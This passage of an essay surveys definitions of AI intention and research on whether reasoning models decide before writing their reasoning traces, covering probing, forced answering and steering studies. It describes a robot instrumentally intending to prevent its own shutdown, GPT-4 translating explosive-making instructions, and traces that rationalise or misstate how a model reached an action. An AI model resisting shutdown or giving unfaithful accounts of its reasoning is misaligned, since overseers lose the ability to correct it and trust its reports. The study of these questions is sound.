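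What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables in the model. Suppose a man diverts a runaway train away from five people and onto a loop that leads back to them, knowing that it will hit someone on the loop and stop. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the death, the man intends the collision but not the death, since the death does nothing to stop the train. If one variable covers both, he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting a person without killing him. It is hard to know how a program divides up events.

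A more troubling example is a student who studies for an exam. Studying itself is worth −1 to her, but it will get her good grades, worth 10, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10, so the total is 19. If we fix only the job, not studying is worth 10. If we fix the grades, the job follows and not studying is worth 20. Since fixing the grades is enough to make not studying the better choice, the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job, although she values it as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and attaching the value of the grades to that instead. Not studying is then worth 20 if we fix both the accomplishment and the job, but only 10 if we fix either alone, so she intends both. But adding a variable to the model surely does not change her aims, so it should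 not change which outcomes the definition counts as intended.

### Intending what one cannot influence

If a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die of lung cancer, and the patient dies anyway, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a condition for intending to *bring about* a particular outcome: that outcome must have the highest expected utility of all the values the agent thinks the variable might take.

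*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this condition fails when the best outcome is a matter of luck. In its example, a program recommends videos to maximise viewing time. An evening's viewing is worth 1 to the program, but on one evening in ten the viewer falls asleep with the app running all night, which is worth 5. The program cannot influence when this happens. On the other nine evenings the viewer will watch something addictive but not something dull, so the program recommends something addictive.

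The program intends to affect how long the app runs, and the best possible running time is all night. Under the 2018 definition, it therefore intends the app to run all night while the viewer sleeps, an outcome it cannot influence. Under the same definition, it does not intend him to watch while awake, even though it chose the addictive video for that purpose.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed that their definition sounds wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars but hardly intends to. They suggested that when speaking of hopes it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best. In the video example, this would add the ordinary viewing but not remove the night's sleep.

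### Guaranteeing an outcome under another action

Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be at least as good as the one it chose, provided that the different action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, the fire costs him 4, and he doesn't care about the car.

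| Guaranteed outcome | Burning the garage | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| The payout | 6 | 10 |
| The loss of Alice's car | 6 | 0 |

If Bob were going to get the payout anyway, he would do better by doing nothing, so he intended to get it. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, Bob would still prefer to burn the garage, so he did not intend her loss. Anscombe's test distinguished the two travellers in the tunnel in the same way.

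The simplest version fails when someone has more reasons than she needs. Alice gives money to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 4. If we guarantee any one benefit, keeping the money is worth only 3, so the simplest version implies that she intends none of them. If we guarantee any two, keeping the money is worth 6. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that, when guaranteed, makes another action at least as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would do so. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, belongs to no such set, because removing it from a set never makes a difference. The student's job still doesn't count as intended,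 for the same reason as before.

The final version deals with luck. A *setting* is one way that all the chance factors might turn out, and we may guarantee an outcome in some settings but not in others. An agent that follows policy *π* intends to cause the outcomes *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, a set of settings *W* that includes *e*, and an alternative policy *π̂* such that

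expected utility of *π* ≤ expected utility of *π̂* when *Y* is fixed, in the settings *W*, as it would be under *π*,

and this is not true of any smaller *Y* or *W*. In the full definition, each outcome in *Y* can have its own set of settings.

For the video program, showing something addictive is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and showing something dull is worth 0.5. If the viewer were certain to watch whenever he is awake, the dull video would also be worth 1.4, so the program intends him to watch then. If the app were certain to run while he sleeps, the dull video would still be worth only 0.5, because the app would have run anyway, so the program does not intend the app to run then. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intends to cause an outcome by their definition, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

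### Instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues represent the agent's model as a *structural causal influence model*, a causal model in which some variables represent the agent's decisions, others its utility, and the rest everything else. Arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. In Bob's case, arrows lead from the fire to the payout and from the payout to his utility. An arrow also leads from the fire to Alice's car, but none leads from the car to his utility.

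An outcome can lie on such a path without being intended. Bob's own losses from the fire lie between his decision and his utility, but if he were certain to suffer them anyway, doing nothing would be worth −4, which is less than 6. Ward and colleagues prove that, for any diagram with such a path, some equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended. The diagram therefore shows which intentions are possible, and which of them the agent has depends on the equations and probabilities.

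The same test identifies *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues as means to something else. Suppose a robot gains 10 units of utility from fetching coffee. To do this, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If each step reduces its utility by 1, the plan yields 7. If the robot were guaranteed the beans, it could skip that step and get 8, so it intends to get them. The same calculation applies to staying switched on, so the robot also intends to prevent a shutdown, even though its utility function doesn't include its own survival.

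Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) had already found the same graphical condition for what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has one if it would gain or lose from being able to control a variable separately from the other effects of its decision. The incentive concerns what would matter to an agent with an optimal policy, so it can differ from an agent's intention, which depends on the reasons for its actual policy. Since the condition depends only on the diagram, designers could check it before training to identify the means an agent might come to intend.

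### Testing behaviour

People who study a trained program usually don't know its utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention by behaviour, so that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. An observer who knew nothing about Bob's finances could test whether he intends to get the insurance money by telling him that the insurer will pay whatever happens, and seeing whether he still burns the garage.

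They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after any change to its environment. The agent must also prefer the alternative policy when the two are equally good. These assumptions rule out the possibility that the agent gets every decision backwards, which could not be ruled out from its behaviour alone.

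Robust optimality is a demanding condition. Suppose a program had learned by Q-learning to burn garages for the insurance. Like the commuter who kept taking the bridge after the tunnel improved, it could not use the insurer's announcement and would burn the next garage too. The behavioural definition would then imply that it did not intend the payout. But if it could keep learning under the new conditions, it would eventually stop burning garages, and the definition would imply that it did intend the payout. Whether the program meets the definition therefore depends on whether we count the learning process as part of the agent.

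*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents might have intentions by a legal standard. It uses the philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of causing a result if he wants it, believes that his act might cause it, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not explicitly require planning, and a program rewarded in training for a result could be said to want it. The paper acknowledges that it may be stretching the idea of belief, since the program has no model of what its actions lead to.

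Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the end. It kept the same policy even when the coin was directly in front of it at the start, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the right. A program trained with the coin in many places did change its route when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They did not check every combination of outcomes that might include the coin, which would have been infeasible.

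Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew one. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

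In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped if the user mentioned a banana, but not an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to the fruit. These demonstrations fit the definition well, but they use particular prompts and don't measure how consistently the model behaves this way.

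In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The behavioural definition awkwardly implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. They compare it to a man who sets out to murder his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model of the situation the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

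A further prompt could have the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guaranteed outcome could not explain the refusal. Such controls are important because language models can respond to a sentence for many reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted a model's reasoning about which way to move on a grid and added a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. The less probable the model's current choice was, the more readily the sentence changed it. The sentence did not guarantee any outcome, so a change in behaviour after an added sentence is weak evidence of intention by itself.

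It can also be difficult to tell whether a response has changed, since a model may word the same advice differently each time. Ward and colleagues count a response as different if its meaning is different. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) develops a more systematic method, which sorts actions into broader categories, works out which category the model would have chosen in the altered situation, and then fills in a specific response. In the heart attack example, the categories might be "call for help" and "take an aspirin". This separates changes in substance from changes in wording if the researcher has chosen suitable categories.

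However, a system can respond differently without changing its policy. A thermostat stops heating if someone lights a fire in the room, but it follows the same rule as before. Training likewise gives a language model one rule for responding to all prompts. If a different answer to a different prompt counts as a change of policy, then so does the thermostat's switching off, and the thermostat seems to intend that the room be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. They think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximising utility, and they say it is unclear how well we can model language models this way.

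One response is to apply the definition to the program's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This avoids questions about what the program believes, but it seems to identify what the designers intended. Aquinas similarly attributed the orderly movement of clocks to the reason of their makers.

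### Measuring how strongly a policy favours an event

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for investigating accidents. They model the situation as a Markov decision process and calculate three probabilities of the event in question, such as a collision. *P*_max is its probability under the policy most likely to cause it, *P*_min its probability under the policy least likely to cause it, and *P*_π its probability under the agent's actual policy. They then define

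intention quotient = (*P*_π − *P*_min) / (*P*_max − *P*_min),

scope of agency = *P*_max − *P*_min.

If a car could make the probability of a collision as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.2, and its policy makes it 0.6, the scope of agency is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and the intention quotient is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8. For a sequence of states, they average both numbers, giving states where the agent had more influence more weight in the quotient. In their experiment, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence that the agent acted intentionally, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it did not, but only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5.

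They applied this to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because the car could have done little to prevent the collision. They therefore examined similar collisions, randomly varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 20 of these added to the original, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intention.

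The researchers also compared three driving policies. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that the first was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore pedestrians, and the third to drive cautiously. Their quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, so the measure ranked them correctly, and it was inconclusive about the reckless driver even after 100 scenarios. However, these were simple test programs, and Cano Córdoba notes that a more thorough validation would compare the measure with people's judgements.

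The measure does not distinguish intended results from side effects. Bob's fire makes the loss of Alice's car certain, and doing nothing would leave the car safe, so the quotient and the scope of agency are both 1. These scores are the measure's strongest possible evidence that he intended to destroy the car, but Ward and colleagues' definition correctly implies that he did not. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only that their method finds incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it has no access to the agent's beliefs. Its advantages are that it does not require the agent's utilities and can identify cases where the agent had too little influence for any conclusion. Investigators could use it to find events that an agent's policy strongly favours, then test whether the agent would still act the same way if those events were guaranteed.

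### What a policy leaves out

All these definitions concern what an agent is acting for. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from intention for the future, but they claim that their definition captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy has committed its later decisions. That claim is doubtful. Suppose two people each decide in January to burn down a garage in March, for a gain of 6. In February, a buyer neither had considered offers each of them 8 for the garage as it stands. One reconsiders her plans whenever anything new happens, so she sells. The other rarely reconsiders, and burns the garage as planned. Under the definition, they have the same intention in January because they chose the same policy for the same reason, but only the second is committed in Bratman's sense.

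Cano Córdoba's thesis does refer to time in its definition of commitment. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible and not yet practically certain. This definition would detect steady pursuit of a goal, but it would also count an agent that had no tendency to stick to its decisions and simply recalculated its best action at every step, always getting the same answer.

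*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead makes commitment part of the agent. It defines an intention as a standing commitment with a condition for how long it lasts, which can be dormant until the situation requires it. The traveller has such an intention while she sleeps the night before her appointment. A designer can build a program that stores such intentions, but an observer who has only the agent's policy would need some other way to find out whether the agent has them.

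## Whether language models decide before they reason

Many language models write out reasons before they act, which seems to give an observer more evidence than a policy does. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a reasoning trace first, which may run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and to answer or act only after a marker that closes the trace. If a user wants to cross the river, the model might write that the bridge is shorter, that the radio reports a queue there and that the tunnel is therefore safer, and then send the tunnel route to the car. This looks like deliberation, since it takes time, compares ways of acting and ends in a practical judgement. The trace can also affect the action, because the model computes the action from text that includes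 the trace.

But people can also give reasons after making up their minds. If the model had chosen the tunnel before writing anything, the same trace would only describe that decision, perhaps inaccurately. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the action. Faithfulness matters because people read traces to check whether a model acted honestly and safely.

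### Three tests

Researchers can look for an early decision by *probing*. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A probe is a small program that learns to predict the model's later action from these numbers. A common kind calculates

P(action) = σ(*w* · *x*),

where *x* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights learned from examples. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If a probe works on activations from just before the trace, information about the action was already there. The model may or may not use that information.

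In *forced answering*, the researcher cuts off the trace after a given sentence, adds the closing marker and the opening words of an answer, and records how the model continues. Repeating this after every sentence gives a sequence of answers. Suppose the model answers "tunnel" with no trace, and then "tunnel", "bridge", "tunnel" and "tunnel" after each of the trace's four sentences in turn. The answer last changed at the third sentence.

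*Steering* tests whether the activations affect the action. The researcher averages the activations that precede one action, subtracts the average for the other action, and calls the difference *v*. While the model is running, the researcher replaces its activations *x* with

*x′* = *x* + *αv*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards the first action and a negative one pushes it away.

### Choices that a probe can read in advance

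In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied probing and steering to tool calls, in which a model runs an outside program, such as a weather service, instead of replying directly. They used two open models, which anyone can download and inspect: Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and GLM-Z1-9B, with 9 billion. They also used two sets of test questions. In When2Call, a model must choose between calling a tool, answering directly, asking for missing information and declining. The other set mixes simple requests that a listed tool can satisfy with requests that none can.

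A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case in which the model calls a tool than to a random case in which it does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Just before the first token of the trace, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.9 in the fourth.

This could mean that the models had already decided, but a probe may also succeed by recognising the type of request. If a user wants to hear a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone could guess that the model will probably decline. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the text of the request alone predicts the action.

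An early tendency is also not yet a choice. In the running-total models of human decisions, a person who starts closer to one bound is more likely to reach it, but she decides only when she reaches a bound. Two results from Esakkiraja and colleagues fit this description. The probes became less accurate about 5 per cent of the way through the trace, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. The prediction from before the trace matched the one at the end in somewhat more than 80 per cent of cases, so the early prediction was wrong in a sizeable minority.

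Steering changed many of the actions. The table gives the percentage that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 test cases for each figure.

| Model and test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, second test | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, second test | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the actions, so merely disturbing the activations does not explain the effect.

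The traces usually changed to fit the new action. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music. When steered towards a tool call, it still noted that the tool did not fit the request, but concluded that the user must want the volume at 100 and set it. Two other language models classified how the steered traces differed from the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the induced tool calls, and in 53 of these they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. Long hesitation was more common when a model was steered away from tool calls. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally ran a search at once, but the steered model questioned at length whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user.

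Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these traces as rationalisations. However, they steered the model throughout the trace and not only before it, so the steering could have acted on the reasoning or directly on the final action. Steering was also more effective when the model reasoned. On When2Call, it induced tool calls in 62 per cent of cases with a trace but only 29 per cent without one. If the action were fixed in advance and the trace only described it, removing the trace should have made little difference. Perhaps steering biased each sentence of the trace, and those sentences helped to produce the tool call. In that case, the model was reasoning badly towards an action rather than rationalising one it had already chosen. Or the longer text may have given the steering more opportunities to act. Steering the model only before the trace would better test whether an early decision controls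 what follows.

### When forced answers stop changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. New answers often lasted only a sentence or two, so the researchers also counted changes while ignoring any new answer that did not last for several sentences. Across four tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

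The average conceals very large differences between the tasks.

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Accuracy lost by removing the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 77% | About 60 percentage points |
| Writing a search query | 37% | Not scored for accuracy |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | About 15 percentage points |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 1% | None measurable |

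"Decide early and explain later" describes the tool choices well but is a poor description of the maths. Choosing a tool from a list may need no deliberation, just as Aquinas thought that a writer does not deliberate about how to form his letters. If so, it is unsurprising that the model's first answer is nearly always its last, and we learn little about how it handles a question that it cannot answer at once. The figure for unchanged answers to multiple-choice questions may also include guesses, because with four options a blind guess before the trace would match the final answer a quarter of the time.

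A forced answer shows what the model would say if someone stopped its reasoning at that point. If the traveller had to leave halfway through breakfast, she might say "the tunnel, I suppose" without having finished deliberating. Her answer would show which way she was leaning, but by Bratman's standard she would have an intention only if she had also stopped treating the question as open.

Although the answer did not change during the last 760 tokens, some of that text may have been useful for checking it. Suppose a check finds a mistake in one of every twenty traces. In the other nineteen, the check comes after the last change and looks redundant, but the model would make more mistakes without it. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer seemed to have settled, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by up to 2 per cent. Most of the omitted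 text was therefore unnecessary for getting the right answer, but a little of it may have mattered.

### A sharp point of commitment

Forced answering is more informative when the model needs the trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) discarded every trace where the model already answered correctly without it or where it raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

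After each sentence, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its forced answer. They define the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that raises this probability most. If the probability starts at 0.2 and is 0.25, 0.3, 0.85 and 0.9 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Every trace has a largest rise, so the boundary is meaningful only if that rise is much larger than the others. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second-largest.

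The boundary often came well before the end of the trace. In Gemma it came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace on average, depending on the task, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The models continued to hedge and recheck after the boundary, but their forced answers hardly changed.

To find out which parts of the trace mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to contest problems. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and cut off everything after it, and in 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary. These results fit the idea that the model finishes working out the answer at the boundary and can then take it from the earlier text, even if later numbers are wrong.

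The text before the boundary also shows signs of real deliberation. In many maths traces, gpt-oss-20b was confident of one or more other answers before it reached its final one, and these traces were more than twice as long as the rest. When it attempted the same problem again, it usually passed through many of the same temporary answers. On problems of this type, then, the model reasons before it decides on an answer, and keeps writing afterwards.

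Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader survey, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which token the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the trace. The two matched at 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58 per cent came after the internal signal had settled, while the model was still writing as if undecided. Replacing the text of these steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

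A probability of 0.3 is closer to a leaning than to a commitment, although Li and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A mismatch also doesn't mean that the reasoning was a pretence, because a model may need the trace to reach a decision even if the trace is a poor guide to when it did. For example, a model that works out the answer at its fifth step and writes it down at its eighth will count as mismatched in between, even if it needed the first five steps. The match tended to be worse where the trace improved accuracy most.

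### Decisions that form during the trace

The best evidence that a model can decide while it reasons comes from a task in which it must choose whether to speak or stay silent. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B parts of synthetic group conversations and asked whether an assistant should intervene at that point, for example because the group had accepted a wrong deadline. The assistant should have spoken in only about 13 per cent of cases.

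Before the reasoning trace, the probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a program given only the text of the conversation. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the probe detected little that couldn't be predicted from the conversation alone. After the trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

Mendi and Bent's probe can detect a decision at the end of the prompt, at least in a model trained to make it there. They trained a version of the model to make the same choice directly, with no trace, and the probe scored 0.997 at that point, against 0.621 for the text alone. This makes it less likely that the probe was just too weak to find an early decision in the original model. The high score after the trace is less informative, because by then the model has usually written what it is going to do, and the probe may just be picking up that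 text.

Reasoning also changed how often Qwen3-8B chose to speak. With a reasoning trace, it chose to speak at 23.2 per cent of the moments that called for silence, down from 98.9 per cent without one. But it also missed 57.9 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6 per cent.

These figures do not show that the content of the trace matters, because reasoning mode alone might make the model more cautious. Mendi and Bent therefore compared traces cut off halfway with traces in which neutral filler of the same length replaced the missing reasoning. The filler changed more decisions than cutting did, so a test that only cut the traces would have exaggerated the importance of the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still moved the model back towards its original decision. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content has a modest but reliable effect.

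The difference from the tool-call experiment may be due to the tasks. It is often obvious from the prompt whether any listed tool fits a request, but deciding whether a remark would help a conversation requires finding an error or a gap and judging whether it is worth interrupting for. Both results would make sense if models settle obvious questions at once and work out others as they write, but nobody has yet confirmed this by running the same test on both tasks.

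In some systems, the trace can control the action almost completely. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that turn camera images into driving commands or robot movements. When they replaced a model's trace with an incorrect one and kept the image the same, its score for choosing navigation commands fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. This does not show that the model's own trace normally determines its decision, because the model might have chosen correctly from the image without a trace.

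Lin and colleagues also trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. For stronger models, this worked better than reasoning first. An explanation written after the action can't have contributed to that choice, though learning to write explanations may still have shaped how the model chooses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models were also trained differently, but the study includes a further test that changes only the order at the time of use.

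### Reading the next word instead of the decision

Probes used partway through a trace have a further weakness. A model must have information about a name in its activations just before writing it, so a probe that finds the answer there may have found only the next word. To distinguish the next option mentioned from the final answer, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a separate probe to predict each from the same point in the trace.

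Researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to write out its reasoning, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off. They tested two probes at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probe for the candidate the model would mention next was correct 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. The probe for the final answer was correct 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

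A probe could predict the model's final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, the probe did no better than chance, but one token before, it was correct 85.7 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only that last position might have concluded that the model had already decided.

To test whether the probe could have missed a signal, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the activations. The probe detected it clearly at a tenth of full strength, so it would probably have found a moderately strong signal of the same form. It could still have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

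In an exploratory test, the researchers also replaced the activations from just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. This fits the idea that what a model is about to mention is separate from what it will conclude, just as a traveller can say "the bridge" while explaining why she won't take it. An attempt to steer the final answer failed its preliminary check, so the study does not show what controls the conclusion.

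The order of the two probes reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, on multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. They again looked at points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat it by only 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The final-answer probe was also predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one, because on questions the model got wrong, its predictions usually matched the model's mistake.

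The reason for the reversal is unknown. The difference in tasks could explain it, since a model may have stored the answer to a general knowledge question but has to compute the answer to an artificial puzzle. However, the model, the type of probe and the positions tested also differed. Han and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by running both models on both tasks with the same procedure, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles.

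These results count most against probes used in the middle or at the end of a trace. They do not directly undermine the early readings of tool calls, because the first word of a trace is not the tool call. The main doubt about those early readings is still whether the probe detects a decision or only the type of request. A successful probe at any point in the trace shows that activations carry information about an answer, but the model is committed to that answer only if it will persist and control what the model does.

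### Harder tasks and larger models

If models decide early mainly when a question is easy, forced answers should change more often on hard questions. Datta and colleagues tested this on three sets of difficult questions.

| Problems | Correct answers | Answer changed during the trace | Share of the trace after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5% | 51% | 67% |
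| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 (contest mathematics) | 73% | 73% | 33% |

The answer changed more often on all three than the 32 per cent average for the original tasks, and on the contest problems two thirds of the trace came before the last change. But the model got almost all of the exam questions wrong and still wrote most of its trace on them after its answer had settled, so difficulty isn't the only influence. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model than on the task.

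Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards, because researchers need a copy of a model to read or alter its activations, and companies keep their largest systems private. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a study of a commercial model by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who looked inside Anthropic's Claude and found that it plans rhyming words before it completes a line of verse. So at least one larger model prepares some of its output well in advance, but planning a rhyme is very different from deciding on an action.

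Mendi and Bent could observe only the outward behaviour of two OpenAI models, neither of them the company's latest. GPT-5.1 spoke at 47 per cent of the moments that called for silence when it answered directly, and at 73 per cent when they prompted it to reason first. For GPT-4o the figure barely changed, from 6.5 to 6 per cent. Reasoning first therefore changed what GPT-5.1 did, making it worse at staying silent, but the comparison can't show when either model settled on an action.

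Nearly all of these tasks also end in a single answer or action. Scalena and colleagues point out that long tasks with tools may not have a single commitment boundary. A program that drives the traveller to her appointment might reason about the route, request a traffic report, and reason again after reading it. It could not have decided to divert because of a jam before it learned of the jam. But it might have been disposed from the start to divert if it found one. A probe that detected this disposition would have found part of a policy, not a decision the model had already made.

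## Attributing intention to people and machines in ethics and law

People often ask whether an agent intended some harm because they want to know whom to blame. If the agent is a machine, their answer depends on what they take intention to be. On a faculty account, intention requires an intellect and a will, so people can conclude that a machine had no intention without examining what it did. Those who accept a policy account have to examine the machine's behaviour and its causes before they can answer.

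### Beings with an intellect and a will

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that draws on Aquinas, describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. It says that engineers, by contrast, call a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it arrives at them. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that only human beings are moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences.

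On this view, no machine has ever intended anything. The note quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Francis granted machines slightly more than Aquinas, who held that clocks and engines choose nothing. But a machine making a technical choice only selects by fixed criteria or statistics, like taking the larger of two values. The Vatican therefore places responsibility on the people who develop, manage and use a system. It holds that the system ultimately pursues goals people gave it, even if nobody can reconstruct how.

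In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to a soul. He argues that only an agent that commits itself to its actions can be morally responsible. Such an agent must treat its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and samples one, and this randomness does not make it the author of what it writes. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without committing itself to either position.

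Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this does little to show that language models don't choose. Psychologists include noise in their models of human decisions without concluding that people never choose. A developer can also turn off sampling so that the model always writes the most probable token, without changing the rest of the computation. Keshet's argument therefore depends on his claim that a model's states mean nothing to it. He bases this claim partly on how models learn to predict text that people wrote. That description of training is incomplete, because developers also train reasoning models on the models' own output, rewarding correct answers.

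Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, object that a machine with the right organisation would have the same states as a person. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't prove that anything has meaning for the machine. That is true, but functionalists can also appeal to the machine's internal organisation, and Keshet gives no test to distinguish an organisation with meaning from an identical one without it.

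The Vatican's position faces the same difficulty, since we can't observe another person's will either. A defender can answer that we have a reason to credit other people with a will, but not machines, because other people share our nature. This is reasonable, but it means no discovery about a machine's behaviour could change the Vatican's conclusion.

### The intentional stance

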